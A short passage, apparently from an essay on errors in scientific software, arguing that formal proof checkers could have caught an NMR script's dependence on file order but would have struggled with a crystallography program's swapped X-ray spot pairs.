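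Scientists can still use proof checkers on their software, and doing so might have caught some of the errors in older tools. An attempt to prove that the NMR scripts gave the same answer regardless of file order would have failed and exposed the fault. Chang's crystallography program would have been harder to verify, because somebody would first have had to specify which member of each pair of X-ray spots was which, and they might have made the same swap as the program.
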